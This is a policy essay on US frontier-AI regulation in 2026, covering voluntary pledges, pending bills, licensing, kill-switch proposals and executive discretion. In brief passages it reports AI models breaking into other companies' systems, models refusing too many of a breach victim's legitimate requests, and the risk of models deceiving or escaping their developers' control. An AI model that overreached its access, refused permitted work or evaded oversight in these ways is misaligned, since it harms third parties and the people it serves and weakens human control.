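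The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons and self-replication, and to share information about risks and attempts to get around safeguards. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, label AI-generated content and report publicly on their models' abilities and limits. The 2026 accord is narrower and drops the promise to report publicly, but has more detail on who inside a company is responsible for safety.

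*ChatGPT Performance Drifts, Apple Grapples With Generative AI*, an issue of The Batch newsletter from that month, called most of the earlier promises so vague that everyone could declare success "without doing much that they don't already do."

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies, including later signatories, on what each had publicly disclosed about keeping its promises. The companies earned about half of the available points on average, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

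These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would score badly. The study is therefore limited evidence of how companies behaved. It also shows why publication matters, because without it outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept its promise. They will have the same difficulty with the new audits if only the boards see the results.

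### A first step towards law, or a substitute for it

Supporters of pledges can point to their speed, since the six companies accepted outside audits when Congress had passed no frontier safety law. Pledges also let companies and officials try out a requirement before a legislature makes it law, which is useful when nobody has much experience auditing frontier models. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, sees the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with room for innovation, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

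A pledge can also weaken later opposition to a law. A company that has called audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone" will find it awkward to tell Congress they are unnecessary. Zuckerberg and Amodei both described the accord as a start.

The 2023 commitments partly support this view. The Center for AI Safety welcomed them, hoping that binding rules would follow, and three months later Executive Order 14110 required developers to report their safety tests. But the administration was already preparing that order when it announced the commitments, so the commitments may not have led to it. The reporting requirement ended when the order was revoked in January 2025.

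The opposing argument is that a pledge relieves the pressure that would otherwise produce a law. In a September poll reported by The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The accord let Trump respond to such concerns five weeks before the midterm elections without any new rules. According to Basu, his adviser David Sacks treated the accord as having achieved its goal. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

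The Federation of American Scientists had warned a few weeks earlier that relying on soft law indefinitely could produce "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability." It accepts pledges but thinks they should lead to statutes.

It is too early to blame the accord for delaying legislation. Duball describes Congress as already at an impasse, and Johnson said that technical progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete. But the critics' case is strengthened by the fact that, three years after the first White House pledges, the companies were again promising to test and control their models and still no federal statute required them to. The six companies could answer the critics by supporting a bill that made the same audits compulsory, as some bills before Congress would.

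A company that wants to bind itself sooner could commit to a yearly outside audit, with a public summary, in the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53. The state's attorney general could then sue if the audit never took place.

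## The frontier AI bills before Congress

Three proposals before Congress, none of which has passed, would replace promises like those in the September accord with legal duties. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The same week, House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

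All three bills would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

### How the override of state laws fell away

In June, Obernolte and Trahan had proposed the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers to publish safety reports before releasing frontier models, report accidents to CAISI and submit to audits by CAISI-licensed organisations. Each violation could have cost $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In return, Congress would have barred states from regulating model development for three years.

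The legal think tank LawAI called the draft a true compromise, meaning that "everyone hates it." It advised Congress not to pass it as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), complained that the draft would turn the existing floor of state law into "a federal ceiling."

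The FRONTIER Act of July kept the core of the draft but dropped its sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. It also narrowed the preemption to three subjects, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, lists them as transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The concession was limited because SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist mostly of transparency and incident reporting rules. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the remaining preemption and the lack of a whistleblower channel.

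In September, Senate negotiators were still planning to override state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block releases. Trahan's revised bill would no longer override stronger state laws.

This change may lose the bill votes. Jay Obernolte, who has long wanted federal law to displace state AI laws, has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the July version, had praised it for setting uniform standards in place of 50 different ones, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Obernolte's office. Members who joined for that reason have less cause to support the new text.

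### The three proposals compared

| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who or what it covers | Developers with large AI research budgets (July version) | The most advanced models | Frontier models |
| Regulator | New one in the Commerce Department | New one in the Commerce Department | New one in the Commerce Department, with powers for CAISI |
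| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Compliance with government safety standards |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with emergency orders |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

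The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its July version covered developers based on how much they spend on AI research, rather than on the compute used for one model. A spending test can cover a company that has released almost nothing. *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions Safe Superintelligence, a start-up worth $32 billion whose website has about 320 words. But the test could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

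The July version also defined a reportable incident more broadly than California's SB 53. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, the definition included theft of a model's weights, loss of control and certain kinds of deception by a model, even if nobody was hurt, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. A developer in OpenAI's position after the Hugging Face break-in would therefore have had a much clearer duty to report than under SB 53, and only 72 hours to do it. The bill would also have created a public register of large developers and required the Government Accountability Office to check every year whether auditors were still independent of the companies they audit.

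The MONITOR Act would create a true licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does in practice. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called truly independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted to make them compulsory.

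The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before internal use and before release. This would avoid the European dispute over models not yet on the market. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Companies would also face civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office.

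Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face, for example, would probably have had a claim against OpenAI under such a law. Such liability doesn't depend on a regulator noticing the problem, and it gives a company a reason to go beyond the minimum standard. It works less well for the worst disasters, because no developer could pay for them.

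The draft is also the first bill to deal directly with how fast AI improves. It would let CAISI make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as computing power, and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A House bill on the same subject, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would mainly direct CAISI to track how well AI systems develop their successors, according to Whitesides's office.

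The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would begin only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the standards would start to apply around September 2028. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set shorter deadlines, with 180 days for each of three sets of rules, but such deadlines can be optimistic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

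### How far the bills would bind officials

Commerce's June letter to Anthropic gave no analysis of the danger, and the company had little chance of challenging it in court, largely because ECRA exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). A new regulator in the same department would have to follow the APA unless Congress gave it the same exemption.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that denies a written application must promptly tell the applicant and briefly explain why. Before suspending a licence, the agency normally has to describe the problem in writing and give the company a chance to fix it, unless public safety requires otherwise. The company could also go to court, but judges would be cautious about overruling a technical judgement on national security, and the model might be out of date by the time they ruled.

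The bills differ more in the guidance they would provide before a decision. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required the regulator to use public notice and comment to set minimum requirements for company safety frameworks and rules for licensing auditors. Developers could read these rules in advance and challenge them. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would set the safety standards that models must meet, and Jacobs's office promises "strong government oversight and due process."

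A licensing law could limit officials' discretion or expand it. Approval under published criteria would be a clear improvement on the unpublished framework of August 2026. But in June, officials could only ask OpenAI to hold back a model until they were satisfied. The MONITOR Act would give them the legal power to hold one back themselves, and they could do so without issuing an order, by leaving a licence application unanswered.

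A deadline would help, though Congress also has to decide what happens when the regulator misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology discusses a June proposal from OpenAI that would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release but would not let it block one. If CAISI did not finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would let unexamined models through. Under a licensing law without a deadline, understaffing would instead delay safe models. A company could ask a court to end an unreasonable delay, but the court case could take longer than the delay itself.

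The SAFE AI Act would expand discretion most in its first 18 months, when the Secretary could stop a model immediately but the detailed standards would not yet apply. Jacobs describes this emergency power as "targeted" at models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and there is a good case for having it early, because a dangerous model could appear before the standards apply. Still, the official who signed the June letter held the same office, and officials could again decide for themselves what counts as serious. The power to limit the growth of capabilities is also broad, because there is no agreed way to measure that growth and CAISI would have to choose both the measure and the limit.

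Finally, unless Congress also amended ECRA, a new procedure would leave the old one in place, and Commerce could still send export-control letters whenever it wanted to avoid giving reasons.

### Shutdown powers, hazard levels and bans

Some other proposals deal only with emergencies. In the House, the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their models. Its sponsor, California Democrat Ted Lieu, says it is needed to prevent "catastrophic harm." The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the government could also restrict a risky model without shutting it down. Republican Senator John Kennedy planned a kill switch bill of his own in September.

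A shutdown power is useful when a model is running on its developer's computers. It comes too late if someone has already stolen the model's weights, and it doesn't help find dangerous abilities before release.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give the testing to the Department of Energy instead. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the department before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department runs the national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, so it has experience with secret and dangerous research. One purpose of the programme, according to the text of U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is to give Congress the evidence it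 needs for later regulation.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework instead of a bill. According to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the framework sets out six principles for legislation and executive action and covers other harms from AI as well as catastrophic ones.

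Another plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), borrows from the rules for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. Within six months, federal agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, and examiners inside the companies would check those safeguards. Developers would then know in advance what safeguards an unusually dangerous model must have, which none of the American measures of 2026 specified.

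*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders's September bill would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's November plan

In October Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

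Registered outside evaluators would test the models and notify the Commerce Department of any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. The draft would also have preempted some state laws.

Of all these proposals, Anthropic's draft would have given officials the least room for arbitrary decisions, but its test was very hard to meet. A model that could teach thousands of people to make a pathogen might be extremely dangerous even if no one could show that an attack was imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder than under existing law to stop a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports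 that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic said it would revise the text.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for considerably more in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training as well as risky releases. He opposes a general pause but proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

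His waiting period and the SAFE AI Act's growth limits have similar aims but would work differently. A fixed number of days is easy to check and leaves officials little to decide, apart from what counts as a "much stronger" model. But it would apply equally to a model that proved safe in a week and one that needed half a year of study. CAISI could adjust the growth limits to the danger, but companies would find them harder to predict.

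### The charge of regulatory capture

President Trump's adviser David Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture," according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry gets the state to regulate it in ways that serve the industry's interests. Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers, evaluators and security staff over billions of dollars in revenue, while a new competitor must pay much the same from a small budget. A company that helps write the rules can also make its existing practices the legal standard. A delay that slowed every company equally would help today's leaders stay ahead.

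Anthropic's October draft gives this charge some support, since the company wrote it privately and the draft would have let developers pay their own evaluators. But critics of the draft feared the opposite kind of capture. Sacks worries that heavy rules will keep competitors out, while Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests produced rules too light to restrain it. Exempting small companies would address Sacks's concern, and government standards with evaluators who aren't paid by developers would address Hashim's.

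Judged this way, the charge is weaker against the main bills than against the October draft. The July version of the FRONTIER Act imposed its duties only on companies with large research budgets, which spares most start-ups. The SAFE AI Act has the government do the testing, so a developer could not choose a lenient evaluator. Amodei's plan would fall heavily on Anthropic, because frontier companies are the ones whose next model is likely to be much stronger. The charge still has force against licensing, because a company with a large Washington office will usually get through compulsory approval more easily than one without.

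### Too much law or too little

The Washington Examiner reports that industry critics of the June draft objected to its data-sharing requirements and to what one called its "aggressive auditing regime". Their best argument is that nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier model well, so Congress might make an unreliable procedure compulsory and give outsiders access to valuable secrets. This is a better reason to let a regulator update the methods by rule than to have no audits, because the same companies have since promised audits in the accord.

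On the other side, a coalition that included ARI (2026), Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders on September 16. It asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The SAFE AI Act would meet all three demands. The FRONTIER Act falls short on the first because there would be no safety standard for the regulator to enforce. The regulator could still block a model, but the developer would have less warning of what might lead to that.

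### What has passed

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven had cleared a committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the original FRONTIER Act was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

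The Senate was no quicker. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, but senators told Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that nothing was moving. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, calls the moment a rare bipartisan one, though Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, found little agreement on what to do even as the pressure grew.

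On September 29, one senator's objection reportedly stopped a bill for mandatory safety reviews. It is unclear whether this was the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The Senate can pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects, so a single objection blocks this route. The bill can still pass, but its sponsors then need the majority leader to schedule floor time, and usually 60 votes to end debate.

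As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires a frontier developer to test a model, report an incident or wait for approval. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill that has not passed by then lapses. Democrats will control the next Congress, according to Hashim and colleagues, which should help the sponsors of all three proposals when they reintroduce them. They will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, and so far only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

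## Published rules and individual decisions compared

While the bills are pending in Congress, a developer planning a powerful model faces published rules in some places and officials' individual decisions in others. This section compares them using the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example, trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose its developer is an American company with $2 billion in annual revenue that keeps the weights private and wants to sell access online everywhere at once.

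### One model under four systems

| | What the developer owes before release | Can it know this in advance? | Who can stop the model? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP; tests, risk mitigation and security; technical documents and a public summary of the training data | Mostly: the threshold is a number, and the Code of Practice gives detail | The Commission, by ordering a restriction, withdrawal or recall | EU courts |
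| South Korea | A risk assessment and a risk management system, if the model is advanced and dangerous enough | Partly: only the compute condition has a number | The science minister can order the company to stop a violation, but plans no sanctions before January 22, 2027 | Korean courts, under general administrative law |
| California | A published safety framework and a transparency report | Yes | Nobody under SB 53; the attorney general can sue for penalties | The state must first prove its case in court |
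| US federal practice | Nothing by law; in practice, perhaps up to 30 days of government access | No: the threshold is classified and the framework unpublished | The Commerce Department by letter, or the White House by a request | Very narrow review of a letter; almost none of a request |

Before training began, the developer could work out most of the published duties from its training plan. Executive Order 14409 applies only if the model passes a classified test of its hacking ability, and the government needs a working model to run that test. By the end of the 87-day training run, the developer would have spent more than $200 million on computing, even at a dollar per chip-hour.

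The possible penalties also vary widely. The maximum EU fine for this company would be $60 million, or 3% of its revenue. California could seek up to $1 million per violation and South Korea about $20,000.

But if the model turned out to be dangerous, the federal government could act fastest, because the Commerce Department could restrict it within hours. California could only sue over broken promises. The European Commission can recall a model, but by early December it had not restricted any, despite the summer's break-ins.

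### What rules and individual judgements cost

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow analyzes when it is worth writing the law in advance. He distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Under a standard, such as a ban on driving too fast, a court decides what the law required after the driver has acted.

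A rule costs more to write, because someone has to study the problem and settle the answer beforehand. A standard is cheap to write but costs more every time someone has to apply it. Suppose a rule costs F to write and r each time officials apply it, while a judgement made from scratch costs s. For n decisions, the rule costs F + rn in total and individual judgement costs sn. The two are equal when

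n = F ÷ (s − r)

In a hypothetical example, a published rule costs $30 million to write and $1 million per model to apply, while an individual judgement costs $4 million per model. The two approaches cost the same at 30 ÷ (4 − 1) = 10 models. Individual judgement is cheaper for five models, at $20 million against $35 million, but the rule is cheaper for 20, at $50 million against $80 million.

A rule also goes out of date. If this one stayed useful for two years and officials had to judge four models a year, they would use it for only eight decisions before rewriting it, and writing it would take more work than it saved. At ten models a year, it would save enough work to make up for the writing within the first year.

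These figures leave out the costs to developers, who have to plan whether or not officials ever contact them. Kaplow includes these costs and points out that people are more likely to follow a law they can look up cheaply. Suppose 30 planned releases each require an extra $500,000 of legal advice because nobody knows what officials want. That adds $15 million to the cost of individual judgement and lowers the break-even point from ten decisions to five.

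The usual complaint about rules is that they cover some harmless cases and miss some dangerous ones. Kaplow treats this as a question of how detailed a law is, which is a separate choice from when its content is decided. A compute threshold is crude because it uses a single number, but a government could publish a more detailed rule based on tests of what a model can do. Individual decisions can also be crude. Commerce's letter of June 12, 2026, for example, cut off all foreigners, including those among Anthropic's own engineers.

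Frontier AI has few developers, which weakens the case for published rules because each rule would apply to few companies. In 2024 the US Department of Commerce expected at most 15 companies to exceed its reporting threshold. But some duties arise much more often than others. Every developer has to protect its model weights all the time, so a published security rule would soon justify the work of writing it. A newly discovered way around one model's safeguards is rarer and harder to describe in advance, so individual judgement is better suited to it.

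### The freedom to go case by case

American law largely lets agencies choose between publishing rules and deciding individual cases. In the leading case, the managers of a utility holding company bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans to reorganise the company. No rule forbade the purchases and nobody found fraud, but the SEC made the managers surrender the shares at cost plus interest so they could not profit from the reorganisation.

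In 1943 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) because the agency had relied on court decisions that did not support it. The SEC then reached the same result by citing its statute and its experience with reorganisations, and the Court upheld that order in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947).

The Court gave three reasons for letting an agency act without a general rule. The agency may face a problem it could not have foreseen, it may have too little experience to commit to a rule, or the problem may vary too much for any rule to cover. The choice between a general rule and individual decisions therefore "lies primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency."

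All three reasons apply to frontier AI. The Court also accepted that an individual decision can undo actions that no rule prohibited at the time, if letting them stand would do more harm. This would help Commerce defend its withdrawal of a model that the government had reportedly approved a few days earlier.

But the Court also said that agencies should make new policy through rules as far as possible. It required an agency to explain an individual decision clearly, because a court may uphold the decision only on the grounds the agency gave. The SEC had explained at length how managers could use a reorganisation to enrich themselves, whereas Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter did not describe the weakness in Anthropic's model. Because ECRA bars most court review of export controls, Commerce could make policy through individual decisions, as *Chenery* allows, with little of the duty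 to explain them that *Chenery* imposes.

Lawson and Postell (2023) think later courts have read the case too generously. They argue, partly from the justices' correspondence, that the Court never meant to give agencies an absolute right to choose between rules and individual decisions, and that the limits in its opinion have largely been lost since.

Justice Robert Jackson, who later wrote the influential opinion in the steel seizure case, dissented. He accused the majority of approving a "power to decide without law," because the SEC could force managers to give up their shares in one case and overlook the same purchases in another. The phrase was a little harsh on the SEC, which had published its reasons. It better describes Lutnick's letter of June 30, which reserved the right to reimpose the controls without saying what would justify it.

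### Uncertainty and unequal treatment

Critics say that individual decisions leave developers unsure what is expected of them, and there is good evidence for this. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy" in June, in which the administration shaped the industry through company-specific interventions, voluntary frameworks and executive actions without stating the rules. A week later, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from a technology think tank, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved.

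At the end of July, after "weeks of uncertainty," *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed the review process and the definition of a frontier model as open questions. Officials finished the framework a few days later, but it could not resolve these questions for companies that were not allowed to read it.

Claims about how the uncertainty will affect the industry are mostly predictions. In a letter of August 3 published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five Democratic senators warned that developers might delay releases or move resources away from frontier work. The known delays are short. Anthropic faced 18 days of export controls, and OpenAI had 13 days of limited preview. No developer appears to have abandoned a frontier model because of these delays, and OpenAI had released a stronger one, GPT-6 Astra, by September.

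Published rules can be uncertain too. Lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. But a developer can read the disputed article, get legal advice on it and eventually get a court ruling.

The government has clearly treated companies differently. Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties, while OpenAI received a request. Commerce also took no action on other models that, by Anthropic's tests, could find the same flaws. The August framework would not cover open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

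Treating developers differently can be fair. Fable 5 was already on the market when officials learned of its weakness, and GPT-5.6 was not, so officials could achieve with a request to OpenAI what required an order to Anthropic. Published laws also distinguish between developers, as California's does with its $500 million revenue threshold. But nobody outside the government can check whether officials had a good reason for treating the two companies differently. The senators asked how the administration would distinguish between isolated jailbreaks, fixable vulnerabilities and unacceptable capabilities, and how it would treat developers with similar models consistently. If the administration published its answer, a developer could compare its own case with a competitor's.

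### Political leverage and incumbents

In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, James Madison Institute analyst Loesel (2026) predicted the political danger in May, four weeks before the executive order. An administration that controls a model's release also controls its developer's revenue and can ask for concessions. Loesel thinks the first concession might be adding a safeguard against cyberweapons, and a later one might be explaining why the model disagrees with federal policy. The article cites China, where algorithm registration grew into approval of what chatbots may tell people.

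The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is the best evidence that officials will use individual decisions this way. One federal court found that the government had punished the company for its speech, although another rejected that claim when it upheld a second designation. The June controls are weaker evidence because the commitments Lutnick obtained all concerned security. No official is publicly known to have required a developer to change a model's political answers as a condition of its release.

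Personal connections have also mattered. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing, was the contact when Amazon raised its concerns about Anthropic's model. Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were meanwhile clashing over who should lead the response. A company in Anthropic's position had to work out which official's opinion counted. That would matter much less if a law named the regulator.

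Publishing the rules would not remove the political danger. China publishes its tests for chatbots, and they include political content. Developers also need a law that limits the conditions officials can set, and courts willing to enforce those limits.

Another prediction is that government review will protect the largest companies. Before the order, AEI, a conservative think tank, warned that licensing could become a "competitive moat" that keeps out the next generation of developers. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* how even a voluntary review could have this effect. The government helps choose which partners get a model early, so taking part can bring a commercial advantage. And because the benchmark is classified, a developer must approach the government to learn whether its model is covered.

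Large companies have an information advantage because officials previewed the August framework mainly to them. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) describes this as leaving everyone else to "work blind." The $2 billion developer in the example could easily be among those left out.

There is less evidence that this has changed who competes. So far the most restrictive decisions have fallen on Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, and smaller companies have mostly escaped attention. The exemption for open-weight models may even help some of them. Damage to competition would probably appear later, if investors or customers came to prefer companies with good contacts in Washington.

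### Public accountability and foreign customers

The weakness in public accountability is already largely visible. Four months after officials finished the framework, the White House does not appear to have published it, and a nonprofit has had to sue for records. Congress has questioned officials, but only after they acted. The head of the export-control bureau explained the June letter at a hearing in July, after the controls had ended.

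Informal requests are even harder to examine. The senators asked how the administration records the changes it asks companies to make to their models, especially when officials mention a possible penalty. If an official makes such a request by phone and the company agrees, Congress, courts and journalists may have no document to find.

Foreign customers have good reason to worry about losing access, since those using Fable 5 lost it without warning for almost three weeks. Axios reported much talk at that month's G7 summit of "tech sovereignty," the idea that countries should depend less on American companies. The shutdown also undercut a programme President Trump set up in 2025 to sell allies packages of American chips, software and models. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that removing the best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" from foreign use showed that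 decision makers no longer cared about the programme's strategy.

It is much less clear whether customers are leaving. RANE, a risk intelligence firm, warned that the restrictions could help Chinese competitors win foreign sales. The senators pointed out that a Chinese AI developer's share price roughly doubled after the June 12 order, even though the developer was on a US trade blacklist. The increase reflects investors' expectations, and possibly other news, but does not show that any customer switched.

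The senators also mentioned that the company that OpenAI's models broke into in July had to investigate the attack with a Chinese model, because American models refused too many of its requests. American developers did lose business to a Chinese model here, but the direct cause was their models' safeguards. The senators suspect that developers made those safeguards too strict because they fear the government. This is plausible but unproven. Axios also notes that foreign leaders know they cannot rely only on their own countries' models. The worry about access is therefore well documented, but a large shift to Chinese suppliers is still a forecast.

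### What discretion does well

Individual decisions are faster than published rules. Commerce restricted two models in an evening, while a significant federal rule takes around eight months. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) argues that even a fast ban at best delays the problem, because other frontier models are probably no more than a few months behind and open-source models less than a year.

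Delaying a model's release can be valuable if banks and hospitals use the time to repair their software. A slow rule is less useful when open models are close behind. If they catch up within a year and the rule takes eight months, it would apply for four months at most before anyone could download a similar model. An emergency restriction can take effect sooner, but the added time helps only if someone uses it, so the restriction should come with a plan for getting the model to defenders.

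Officials may also have information they cannot publish. For example, an intelligence agency might learn from a source inside a foreign government that hackers there have found a way around a model's safeguards. Explaining this publicly could expose the source and help other hackers find the same weakness. The restriction on Mythos 5 is hard to explain from the public evidence, and officials may have had a similar reason for it. But secrecy would also hide a mistake, so someone independent has to see the evidence.

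The best argument for discretion is that nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. A developer might train a model with less compute than a law's threshold and still get unusual hacking skills, or users might discover an ability months after release. Fable 5's weakness, for example, came to light only after launch. A law with only fixed thresholds would give officials no way to respond in such cases. The EU lets the Commission designate models below its compute threshold, but under published criteria.

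### Designs that combine both

The lightest proposal, a "kick the tires" scheme by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier discussed in Lawfare, would keep testing voluntary. Developers would give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, access to models with new capabilities a few weeks before release. The scheme needs no new legislation and gives the government time to warn people who run vulnerable systems. But testers can miss a weakness that appears after launch, as happened with Fable 5, and the scheme gives the government no new power to deal with one.

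A stronger design would publish the kinds of ability that matter and how the review works, and keep the test questions and exact thresholds in a classified annex. The senators asked for an answer in this form, with an unclassified letter and, if necessary, a classified annex.

The $2 billion developer still could not calculate whether its model would pass. The government could help by publishing a level of ability below which any model is acceptable, so that only developers of more capable models had to ask. It could also promise an answer within a fixed number of days. In a May letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested deciding coverage by developer instead of by model, because a model's abilities also depend on the computing power and software around it. A company would then know from the start whether it had to take part, although this approach could miss a newcomer with one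 dangerous model.

Emergency orders could expire automatically. Similarly, under American workplace law, the Labor Department can issue an emergency safety standard that binds employers at once, but it must follow it with a permanent standard within six months.

For AI, Congress could let the Commerce Department restrict a model immediately for 14 days, but require the department to give written reasons within three days and allow the company a week to respond. If this had been the law in June, the order against Anthropic would have expired on June 26 unless Commerce renewed it. Before then, the department would have had to answer Anthropic's evidence that older models could find the same flaws. It could still have kept the controls for the full 18 days, but it would have had to explain why it needed the last four.

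Expiry dates work badly if renewal is routine. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Congress could make each renewal harder than the one before, for example by letting the department extend an order once and requiring a judge's approval after that.

Written reasons would be useful even after a decision. If Commerce explained why a particular jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, the next developer could compare its own problem with that one. After several such decisions, officials would have much of the material for a rule, and each new case would need less work. The duty to give reasons should also cover informal requests, or officials would have an incentive to avoid it by telephoning instead of sending an order.

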